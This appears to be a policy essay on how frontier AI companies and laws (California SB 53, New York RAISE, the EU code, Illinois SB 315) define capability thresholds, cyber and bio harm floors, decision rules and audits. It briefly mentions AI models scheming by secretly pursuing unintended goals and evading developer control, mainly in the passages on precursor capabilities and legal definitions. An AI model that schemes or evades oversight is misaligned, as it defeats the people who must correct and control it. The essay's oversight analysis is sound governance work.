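Apart from the $500 billion total, most of the inputs are the researchers' assumptions, which they state openly. They chose figures for ten kinds of attack to add up to that total. They also chose the exposure factors without citing evidence, so the low figure for vetted users mostly reflects an assumption that vetting works. They recommend treating the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

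California's $1 billion limit is also a poor match for the $67.9 billion estimate, because the limit applies to a single incident and the estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each would total $1 billion, though none would be close to a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough reference point.

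The calculation also omits part of the harm that the formula counts. In the invented example above, $30 million of the added harm comes from the 200 extra attempts and $50 million from the original 1,000 attempts succeeding more often. The $67.9 billion includes only the first kind. For the six most common kinds of attack, Anterola and colleagues assume that the extra AI-assisted attempts succeed more often than attacks do today, but they leave the success rate of existing attackers unchanged. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded at the same rate as the extra attempts, the same inputs would give about $164 billion, and the permitted exposure would fall to about 0.6%.

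Other changes would lower the total. The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, which probably matters most against phishing and other common attacks. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from these attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume a 60% success rate, taken from a simulated network, but multiplying their estimates for the individual stages gives only 8.4%. They don't resolve this discrepancy. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

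The estimated harm from public access stays far above $1 billion under each of these changes, and even the lowest estimate of cybercrime gives $13.6 billion, so the conclusion about public access looks robust. But by the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion per year, because nearly all of that harm comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware. A company that took the $1 billion limit literally would have had to restrict models much weaker than Mythos Preview. The calculation therefore can't show which capability should be the threshold, even though working back from harm was originally meant to find it.

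### A floor based on a 32-step attack

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber floor on a simulated attack rather than on the dollar figures. The attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated corporate network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps at a rate distinguishable from zero, using up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per run.

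The token limit matters because models do better with more tokens, and AISI found no point at which this stopped. A model that fails every run at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, so without a fixed limit two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

To prevent a single lucky run from triggering the floor, Anterola and colleagues base the rule on a confidence interval. The floor applies when the lower end of an exact interval for the completion rate is above zero. But this gives no protection, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. With ten runs and the usual 95% interval, the lower ends are:

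| Completed runs out of ten | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 26% |

The rule therefore means "at least one completed run", so more runs make it easier to trigger. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would trigger it in about 10% of ten-run tests and 63% of hundred-run tests.

A stricter rule could require the lower end to be above 5%, which takes at least three completions in ten runs. A model with a true rate of 5% would then trigger the floor about 1% of the time, down from 40% under the original rule. But a model with a true rate of 20% would fail to trigger it about two thirds of the time. With 50 runs, the stricter rule would require at least seven completions, and the model with a true rate of 20% would trigger the floor about 90% of the time.

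The stricter rule isn't necessarily better, since an attacker can also try repeatedly, and one genuine success shows that the model can do the whole attack. The best reason to require more evidence is that a scoring error or other fault in the test could have produced the success. Repeating the successful run and checking its record would address that more directly than a confidence interval would.

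Anterola and colleagues use a figure of two completed runs out of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's system card, and six out of ten for Mythos Preview, from AISI. AISI had earlier reported three out of ten for Mythos Preview. All these results would meet the original floor, but GPT-5.5 would fall below the stricter one. Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons. If two models both had a true success rate of about 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more runs, as between AISI's two results, about a quarter of the time.

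Anterola and colleagues also argue that the first completions came at about the point where OpenAI itself recognised a meaningful threshold. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and that model completed none of its ten runs. The floor would not have changed OpenAI's decision, though it would have mattered more at Anthropic, which had no formal cyber threshold when it announced Mythos Preview in April.

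The simulated attack is still a much better test than a phrase like "sufficient uplift", because it resembles what the companies are worried about and an independent body can run it. However, it always uses the same way into the network, and success in it doesn't show how often a model would succeed against real companies. It will also stop distinguishing between new models once they all complete it. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest higher floors for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

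### Why there is no biological floor

Researchers can't yet use the same formula to set a floor for biological weapons, because they have no good data for any of its three terms. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such an attack succeeds from start to finish, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Biosecurity researchers would mostly be comparing experts' opinions, without the data on victims' losses that cybercrime researchers can use to correct a bad estimate.

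Thirty years without an attack would be unlikely if the true rate were much above one per decade. But that is a very loose upper limit for an event that could kill thousands of people, and it doesn't show how much a new model changes the risk.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning it to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. This shows why a model's high score on a knowledge test may mean little for the overall risk. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of completing all the physical work, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would only double the overall chance to 1%, while one that raised the chance of completing the physical work to 10% would increase it to 5%.

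The available tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. Anthropic's trials with people cover more of the process, but other groups can't replicate them. In those trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Experts found the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

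Anterola and colleagues did describe a possible floor. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the resulting risk ratio was above a value such as 2 and most of the help came at the physical stages. This is reasonably cautious, because a 10% chance that the risk doubles would meet the first condition. But it is no longer a limit on expected harm, because a ratio leaves out the initial risk.

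Righetti and Halstead, cited by Murray and colleagues, estimate how much the chance of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus of a certain complexity. Such estimates can help people reason about the risk, but the data are too poor to support a rule that every company must follow. Anterola and colleagues were right not to make up a number, and their analysis at least identifies what is missing: a test that covers the whole process, and expert estimates for the physical stages.

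### Detecting a break in the trend of AI progress

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues abandon expected harm because faster progress could lead to many kinds of harm, and nobody can yet model them all. Their floor applies when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. To measure the rate of improvement, they divide a model's gain over an earlier model on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the time between the two, then compare the result with the trend.

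This was tried on Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about four and a half months earlier, so the rate of progress was 43.6 points per year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the floor.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Anterola and colleagues argue that it matches Anthropic's doubling because both add 12 months of extra progress. Three months at five times the usual pace produces 15 months of progress instead of 3, and a year at twice the usual pace produces 24 months instead of 12.

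However, the two rules treat a long, moderate acceleration very differently. A company that ran at three times its old pace for two years would gain four extra years of progress without reaching the floor of five times. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, about 1.9 times, is also far below that floor. A sharper definition of this kind would have settled the dispute over Anthropic's threshold by putting the company well below it, which is a poor outcome if a doubling already warrants an early warning.

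The floor is also sensitive to release dates. If a model scoring 175 had come out 60 days later than Mythos Preview did, its measured rate would have fallen to about 3.5 times the trend. Anterola and colleagues recognise that companies could delay releases to lower the rate, and suggest that auditors may need to see the models earlier. They also don't check whether AI caused the acceleration. They argue that faster progress makes other risks worse whatever its cause, which is a reasonable justification in a warning system.

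### False precision

The main objection to all these methods is that they can make guesses look like measurements. A figure such as $67.9 billion sounds much better established than "severe harm", even though changing one assumption can more than double it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty lets them reach the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". For example, a company that needed its exposure factor to be below 1.5% could probably justify an estimate of 1.4%.

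Murray and colleagues reply that vague predictions are worse, because nobody can show that they are wrong. If a company predicts that its model will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any later figure fits. If it predicts a tenfold increase and losses barely change, it has to re-examine its assumptions. Writing the assumptions down also lets people see which ones they disagree about. For instance, readers can check the effect of leaving out existing attackers only because Anterola and colleagues published their inputs.

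This reply is strong for large predicted effects in areas with good data, but weaker for the effects these estimates predict. An extra $67.9 billion would raise the cost of cybercrime by about 14%, while estimates of that cost vary by a factor of ten. Researchers could use consistent yearly surveys to detect smaller changes than that range suggests, but they would still have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects crime. There may never be enough biological attacks to test a prediction about them.

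Publishing the inputs does little to reduce the incentive to choose favourable ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate outside assessors to estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person can easily steer the total, and having regulators check the result. Jackson and colleagues also call for independent evaluation, and for institutions that keep the risk models up to date.

Even with those protections, the uncertainty is too large to justify approving a model just because its estimated harm is slightly below a limit. The estimates are more useful for deciding what to measure next. In the cyber calculation, the difference between $67.9 billion and $0.32 billion depends entirely on how well a company can keep criminals out. Auditors could test that by trying to open accounts under false identities, and the results would be useful even if the $500 billion figure were badly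 wrong.

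## What the law requires of a threshold

Anterola and colleagues took their $1 billion figure from a California law, which uses it to define the risks a company must have a policy for. The law doesn't limit how much risk a company may take, and it lets the company decide how capable a model must be before the policy calls for stronger safeguards. New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same rules. The European Union goes further and expects companies to make their thresholds measurable.

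### The Seoul promise

The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) came before these laws and is voluntary. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and xAI, agreed in May 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. According to a UK Government press release, the companies would take advice on these thresholds from trusted bodies, including their own governments where appropriate. If the companies couldn't keep a risk below a threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

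This was close to the limit on risk that Campos had asked for in 2023. But the commitment doesn't specify who decides what is intolerable, and in practice each company has decided for itself. Most wrote capability thresholds without stating how much risk they would accept. The promise to stop development was strict, but each company could word the threshold for stopping as loosely as it liked.

### What California and New York define

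California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

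- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices.

The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York's figure as 100 people, but the amended Act uses fifty.)

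Severity is the clearest part of the definition. "Material risk" gives no probability, so it could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Similarly, "materially contribute" doesn't specify how much a model must contribute. Suppose a group would have needed six months to prepare an attack that killed 60 people, and a model cut this to five months. The model helped, but the law doesn't specify whether saving one month is material. Meta's framework doesn't resolve this either, because it defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor".

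The seven items needed to test the 2023 Anthropic threshold also show how much these laws leave to the developer.

| Item | What the California and New York laws provide |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | No level of skill, money or numbers |
| Task and outcome | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by one of three routes |
| Baseline | Partly fixed: leaves out information already public in a similar form |
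| Size of effect | "Materially contribute" |
| Elicitation and tools | Nothing |
| Accepted evidence | The developer chooses, but must publish a summary of its results |
| Decision rule | The developer describes how it applies safeguards and reviews them before release |

The law's baseline is better than those in some company frameworks. The law excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind a chatbot. A company can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This avoids part of the moving-baseline problem, though the problem could return if people post chatbots' answers on ordinary websites.

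Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must have thresholds, but the law doesn't require them to include a number, a named test or wording that an outsider could apply. A framework that defined a threshold with the words "significantly help" and explained that senior staff would weigh the test results would probably comply.

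California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" every year and aim for versions that people outside a company can verify. The law sets no such aim for capability thresholds, so an outsider may find it easier to check whether the law covers a company than whether the company's model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

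OpenAI's experience suggests that specifying the severity of harm does little to make a capability threshold more precise. When OpenAI adopted the law's much lower figures for harm in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it barely changed the capability levels that require safeguards.

New York's law requires companies to describe their thresholds "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act. The office could perhaps use those rules to make thresholds more specific, by requiring every framework to state a baseline and name the tests behind each threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had objected to the original bill because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March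 2026 made the companies' duties clearer, but companies can still leave their thresholds vague.

### Measurable tiers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out in July 2025.

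The code's safety and security chapter is more demanding than the American laws. For each major risk, a company should define tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company can use other criteria.

The company must also set acceptance criteria, its rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough to go ahead. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide this and justify why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. It then adds a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable with that margin, the company should not proceed as planned.

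These rules address two faults in company thresholds. Under them, a tier that nobody can measure is a defect even if the company follows its framework perfectly, and a company must not run out of thresholds as its models improve. For example, Astra has already reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. If OpenAI has no higher tier, the code would require it to add one or use another suitable criterion.

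"Measurable" is still open to interpretation. A strict reader would expect two competent testers to reach the same answer. A lenient one might accept "significant uplift" because the company runs uplift studies, even if it never states which result counts as significant. The company also decides where each tier starts, so it could set a threshold that is exact but much too high. A framework can also use the code's terms without giving values for them, as xAI's 2026 framework does with "risk tiers" and "safety margins".

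The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. A fine of that size could make the strict reading of "measurable" important, but only if the Commission adopts that reading.

### Whether penalties reward vague promises

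California can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Vague thresholds could make these fines hard to impose. A company that promises to withhold any model giving "significant" help can nearly always argue that the help was not significant, whereas it would clearly break a promise to withhold any model scoring above 75% on a test if it released one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted in 2025 that it was legally unclear what would violate a framework.

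Strict, exact promises carry the most legal risk, but vague promises are not necessarily the safest. Suppose a company thinks it has a 30% chance of breaking a strict numerical limit, a 5% chance of losing a court case over a vague one, and no chance of breaking a very lax numerical limit. With a $1 million penalty, the expected fines are $300,000, $50,000 and zero. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to make promises that are easy to keep, and these can be exact. A judge might also interpret a vague word like "significant" more strictly than the company expected.

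The fines are too small to explain much by themselves. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Bad publicity from a clear violation would probably cost more than the fine, but it would hurt companies with exact promises most.

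Changes to the frameworks since SB 53 took effect are mixed evidence for the worry that its penalties discourage exact thresholds. xAI fits the worry best, since in June 2026 it deleted numerical limits that it had repeated in December 2025. It had earlier made an exception to one of those limits for Grok Code Fast 1. If SB 53 had been in force then, the exact limit would have given California's attorney general something definite to enforce. However, Meta published a 75% test score as a trigger for further testing in April 2026, and Anthropic made its threshold for novel biological weapons more concrete in May, after dropping its rule for doubtful cases in February. The companies had many other reasons for these changes, so there is too little evidence to show that the penalties caused any of them.

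A vague threshold can also weaken an exact promise attached to it. OpenAI's commitment to halt development of a Critical model that lacks suitable safeguards is clear enough to enforce, but it applies only once OpenAI decides that a model has reached that level. To challenge the work on Astra that continued in August 2026, an attorney general would first have had to prove that the model already met a definition containing the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems".

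### Disclosure and misleading statements

California and New York also require companies to publish information that makes vague promises easier to check. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

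xAI's deleted limits would be a natural test of the duty to justify changes. Removing every numerical limit looks like a material change, and xAI's new framework gives no reason for it. The law doesn't require the justification to be in the framework itself, so its absence there does not prove a violation. The 30-day period is also long by the standards of the industry. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological weapons only two weeks before releasing a model that it judged against the new wording.

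The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Vague wording gives less protection here, because what the company believed matters. If its leaders privately agreed that a model significantly helped attackers and then publicly denied it, they could hardly defend themselves by saying that "significantly" has no exact meaning. In California, employees responsible for these risks can report such a case to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them.

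A numerical threshold still makes a misleading statement easier to identify. Anthropic's August 2026 public report left out how close the company was to its threshold for AI research. The report would probably still qualify as good faith, because Anthropic's central estimate was just below a doubling. But METR could explain exactly what readers had missed. If the threshold had required only a "substantial" acceleration, METR would have had more trouble showing that the report understated anything.

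Anthropic was more open in November, when it told prospective investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. The risk of costly lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus may have encouraged this candour. The change is weak evidence that it did, because METR was about to publish its findings and newer models had strengthened the case that the threshold was near.

### What an auditor could check

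Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit from January 2028. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law has no such requirement.

It is not obvious who is qualified to do these audits. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, saw nothing in the bill that would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Later amendments clarified this, and the version the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires auditors to have access to expertise in frontier AI safety. The auditor and the company may not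 have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result.

That version gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of published documents. The company can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act and describes any deviations, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

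Such access would help most where a company has exact figures but keeps them secret, as OpenAI does with its indicative scores and Google DeepMind with its alert thresholds. An auditor could compare the dated figures with the company's later decisions, even though the public thresholds contain no numbers.

| Threshold | What an auditor could check | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
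| Meta: 75% on simple hacking challenges | Rerun the test and confirm that Meta did the harder tests before release | Whether the challenges are a good proxy for real attacks |
| Anthropic: a doubling of AI progress | Recalculate the pace with unreleased models and see when Anthropic's own estimate reached two | Which earlier pace to use, and whether AI was a "substantial" cause |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | Whether OpenAI fixed its indicative scores before testing and reviewed every model that reached one | Whether the targets were "reasonably hardened" |
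| Google DeepMind: "sufficient uplift" in cyberattacks | Whether anyone changed an alert threshold after seeing the results, and why | Whether the added harm would be "severe" |

Even if a company had no secret figures, an auditor could check whether it had been consistent. Suppose its staff judged a 50% improvement in novices' plans to be significant for one model, but not a 70% improvement for the next. The company might have a good reason, such as a more able comparison group, but it would have to explain that reason. The auditor could also check whether the right people made the decision, whether they saw the unfavourable results, and whether testers put as much effort into drawing out the model's abilities as the framework promised.

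Financial auditors face a similar problem when they look for "material" errors in a company's accounts. Before they start, they usually choose a working figure, often about 5% of pre-tax profit. An AI auditor could ask a company to write down a working definition of "significant" before the company tests its next model. But financial auditors can rely on long experience of which errors matter to investors, while nobody has comparable experience of how much uplift leads to an attack.

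These checks would take a lot of work. METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress took about eleven weeks and covered only one threshold. An Illinois auditor would have to cover the whole framework every year.

The audit covers whether the company complied with the Act, not whether its thresholds are in the right place. A company that followed its process and described its thresholds as the law requires could pass with a threshold of "significant help". The auditor can recommend better compliance procedures and might well suggest a written definition of that phrase, but the Senate's version doesn't require the company to adopt it.

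## Decision rules agreed in advance

An auditor can hold a company to a rule only if the company wrote the rule down before it saw the results. A precise definition is only part of such a rule. Suppose a framework defines "substantial" uplift as a doubling of the share of novices who succeed, and a trial then finds a ratio of 1.6, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.4. The definition doesn't specify whether the company should release the model, add safeguards or run another trial, or how long it may take to decide.

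A decision rule, agreed before testing starts, links each possible result to an action, sets a date for the action and covers the case where the result is unclear. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, quotes UK government guidance that thresholds should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. Even with such thresholds, a company still needs a rule for what it must do when a model meets one, and for what to do when nobody can tell yet whether it has.

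### Karnofsky's tripwires

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, set out the basic form in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company identifies a "tripwire" capability, and a model that has it needs additional safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, then proposed criteria for choosing tripwires, along with six candidates covering weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and AI research. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

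By his criteria, a tripwire should mark an ability that might appear fairly soon and could plausibly lead to enormous damage, meaning a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build. He reasoned that if they are quick and cheap, a company should adopt them as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible and doesn't need a threshold.

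His tripwire for basic weapons concerns an attacker with a college education, a moderate amount of time and money, and no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if it can advise this attacker as well as a human expert could, giving the attacker a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He put illustrative figures for phrases like this in footnotes, for each company to adjust to its own risk tolerance.

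Karnofsky's most useful idea is to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For basic weapons, novices would use the model to attempt safe laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon, while a control group worked without it. He also suggested letting some participants consult a human expert remotely, which would show how much an expert-level model could add before one existed. For state weapons programmes, he pointed to the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists with new PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

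Karnofsky also explained that companies had managed with vague thresholds until then because a model that fails easy tests is far below a threshold under almost any reading of it. Companies have to choose a reading only once models pass those tests. No harder test is left after the limit eval, so Karnofsky thought that if a model does well on it, a company should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

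This covers a clear pass but not a middling result. He wanted to know whether the novices would succeed "a reasonably high percentage of the time" and do better than the control group, and two people could look at the same trial and disagree on both points. The 2025 laboratory trial, which was close to the limit eval he had in mind, had a middling result.

### Clearing a model with a margin

Limit evals are slow and expensive, so companies mostly rely on rule-out evaluations. In Karnofsky's version, evaluators start from the limit eval and look for a cheaper task that a model would have to manage to pass the limit eval. A model that fails this task would very probably fail the limit eval too.

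The company also needs a safety margin, because a test score can understate what a model can do. In an invented example, experts think a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on a troubleshooting test. The measured score might be 5 points too low by chance, better prompting might add 10 points, and further training before the next test might add 8. The company should then clear only models that score below 57.

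A score between 57 and 80, such as 70, doesn't show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Without a rule for scores in this range, the company can decide afterwards that its margin was too generous. It could instead promise beforehand to give such a model the stronger safeguards, or to run a harder test and not release the model until the result is in. Meta's framework does something like the second with its 75% score on hacking challenges.

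Even a good margin doesn't last long. If new models gain 8 points every three months, scores will rise from 57 today to 80 in about nine months, and from then on developers can't use the test to clear a new model.

### Precursor capabilities and safety cases

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted companies to replace their separate capability levels with a shared list of smaller skills. He calls these "precursory capabilities", meaning skills a model must have to do something dangerous. For instance, a model that attacks a company's network unaided must at least be able to find a way in and move from one machine to another. Pistillo's own example breaks down the skills needed for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

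Such a list would give earlier warnings than a single threshold, because a company could see a model acquire the skills one at a time. It would also make companies' tests comparable. Pistillo proposed that the Frontier Model Forum start the list and that standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) complete it.

He combined the list with safety cases. At a minimum, a company would write one before training a model further, before using it internally and before releasing it. If the model was "plausibly capable" of a listed skill and the company could not show that the model was safe, the company would have to take measures it had named in advance. This handles doubt better than most company frameworks do, because the company has to show that the model is safe and must act if it can't.

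The word "safe" is the weak point, because somebody still has to decide whether the safety case (the argument that a system is safe) is convincing. Part of the vagueness therefore moves from the threshold to the safety case. Pistillo acknowledged that safety cases for AI were still best guesses, far from the quantified guarantees that the nuclear and aviation industries can give.

The claim that a skill is necessary can also be wrong. Suppose a list says a model must be able to read photographs of cell cultures before it can help a novice in the laboratory. A model that can't read images might still help a novice who describes the cells in words. Lacking a precursor skill rules out danger only if no tool, person or other model can supply it.

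Pistillo took seriously the objection that such a list would come too late. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, and Anthropic published eight versions of its policy in less time. Experts might also never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe. If so, companies might do better to agree on what "meaningfully improved assistance" means. He replied that companies could start with the skills they already agree on and let the formal standard follow. That would probably work for cybersecurity, where a tester can observe most of the steps, but less well for biology, where the physical steps involve people.

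### Who applies the rule

None of these proposals prevents a company from misreading its own results. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress and for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would have ongoing access like an employee's and would check whether a company follows its stated training and safety practices. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that they could publish their findings independently, subject to security and confidentiality limits.

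Anthropic committed to this on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also asks who decides what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough.

Whether a decision rule was agreed in advance matters more than how much access an outside evaluator has. An evaluator with every document could confirm that a trial produced an interval of 1.1 to 2.4, but without a rule for how the company should respond to that result, the evaluator could only offer another opinion about it. Evaluators are most useful where the company has already committed to an action and might be tempted not to take it.

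### A complete rule for "substantially increase"

Trying to turn the misuse sentence in Anthropic's 2023 policy into a full rule is one way to test whether anyone could write one. The version below takes most of its details from the 2025 laboratory trial.

| Item | What the rule states |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | People with some science education and at most two weeks of laboratory experience |
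| Task and outcome | Completing harmless tasks that imitate building a virus, within eight weeks |
| Baseline | The internet and textbooks, without language models |
| Size of effect | Twice the success rate |
| Elicitation and tools | The model without its safety classifiers, and training in how to use it |
| Accepted evidence | A randomised trial with the main outcome and analysis registered in advance, reported as a ratio with a 95% interval |
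| Decision rule | If the whole interval is above 2, the model has crossed the threshold and needs the stronger safeguards. If the whole interval is below 2, the trial has ruled the threshold out. If the interval includes 2, or no result is ready by the release date, the stronger safeguards apply until better evidence arrives |

The trial estimated a ratio of 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes the twofold threshold, so the result is unclear and the safeguards apply. If the threshold were fivefold, the whole interval would be below it. The same trial would then rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and the company could release the model without the stronger safeguards.

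This estimate would not qualify under the rule, because the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. However, the interval for the registered outcome, completing all three core tasks, also ends at 2.62, so the rule gives the same answers.

| Result | Twofold threshold | Fivefold threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task (0.74–2.62), chosen afterwards | Unclear, so safeguards apply | Ruled out |
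| Core tasks (0.24–2.62), registered in advance | Unclear, so safeguards apply | Ruled out |

The result therefore depends on whether the number chosen is two or five, and the trial can't show which is right. That depends on how much harm the extra successes would lead to and how much of that harm a company or government is willing to accept. Agreeing on the rule in advance makes someone choose the number before they know which answer it will give.

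#### How often the rule would give no answer

Unclear results would be common. With an interval as wide as the one for a typical task, the estimate would have to be below about 1.06 to rule out a doubling, or above about 3.8 to show one. Even if a model gave novices no help, a trial this precise would fail to rule out a doubling more than 40% of the time. Halving the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale, which takes roughly four times as many people, would narrow the unclear range to about 1.5 to 2.7.

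Using a 95% interval is also a choice. If the per-task result is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 13% chance that the true ratio is above 2. A company's rule could instead be to apply the safeguards if that chance exceeds 10%, which it does here, or 20%, which it does not. Anyone who thinks a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm should prefer the lower figure and write it into the rule beforehand.

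#### Closing the loopholes

The phrase "until better evidence arrives" gives the company a reason to pay for a larger trial, but it also gives the company a reason to repeat trials until one is favourable. If a model's true ratio is exactly 2, a single trial would wrongly clear it about 2.5% of the time. A company that ran ten independent trials and relied on the most favourable would have about a 22% chance of clearing it. The rule should therefore require the company to register every trial and pool the results.

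The decision rule should also specify how long a result lasts. Evidence about a mid-2025 model can't be used to clear a late-2026 one, so each clearance needs an expiry date or has to lapse when a clearly stronger model arrives. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. The simplest solution is to count that result as unclear.

The rule wouldn't have changed the precautionary release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the trial had not started. When the results appeared in February 2026, a fivefold threshold would have allowed Anthropic to remove the safeguards from Opus 4, but a twofold threshold would not have.

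### What happened to Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's first policy had a nearly complete rule for autonomy, with a pass mark that triggered ASL-3 and a pause in training if the safeguards weren't ready. In October 2024 Anthropic removed the named tests from the policy. SaferAI criticised the change for replacing criteria that outsiders could check with more general descriptions. In a separate report that Pistillo cites, the group argued that loosely defined thresholds can't effectively trigger safeguards.

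Anthropic had good reasons to replace its placeholder tests, but it could have published a new provisional test with each revision. Instead, it dropped the numbers, which removed the link between a test result and an action.

In May 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of its ASL-3 security standard, just as it first had to meet that standard. Its argument for the change may well be correct, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic had no model waiting for release.

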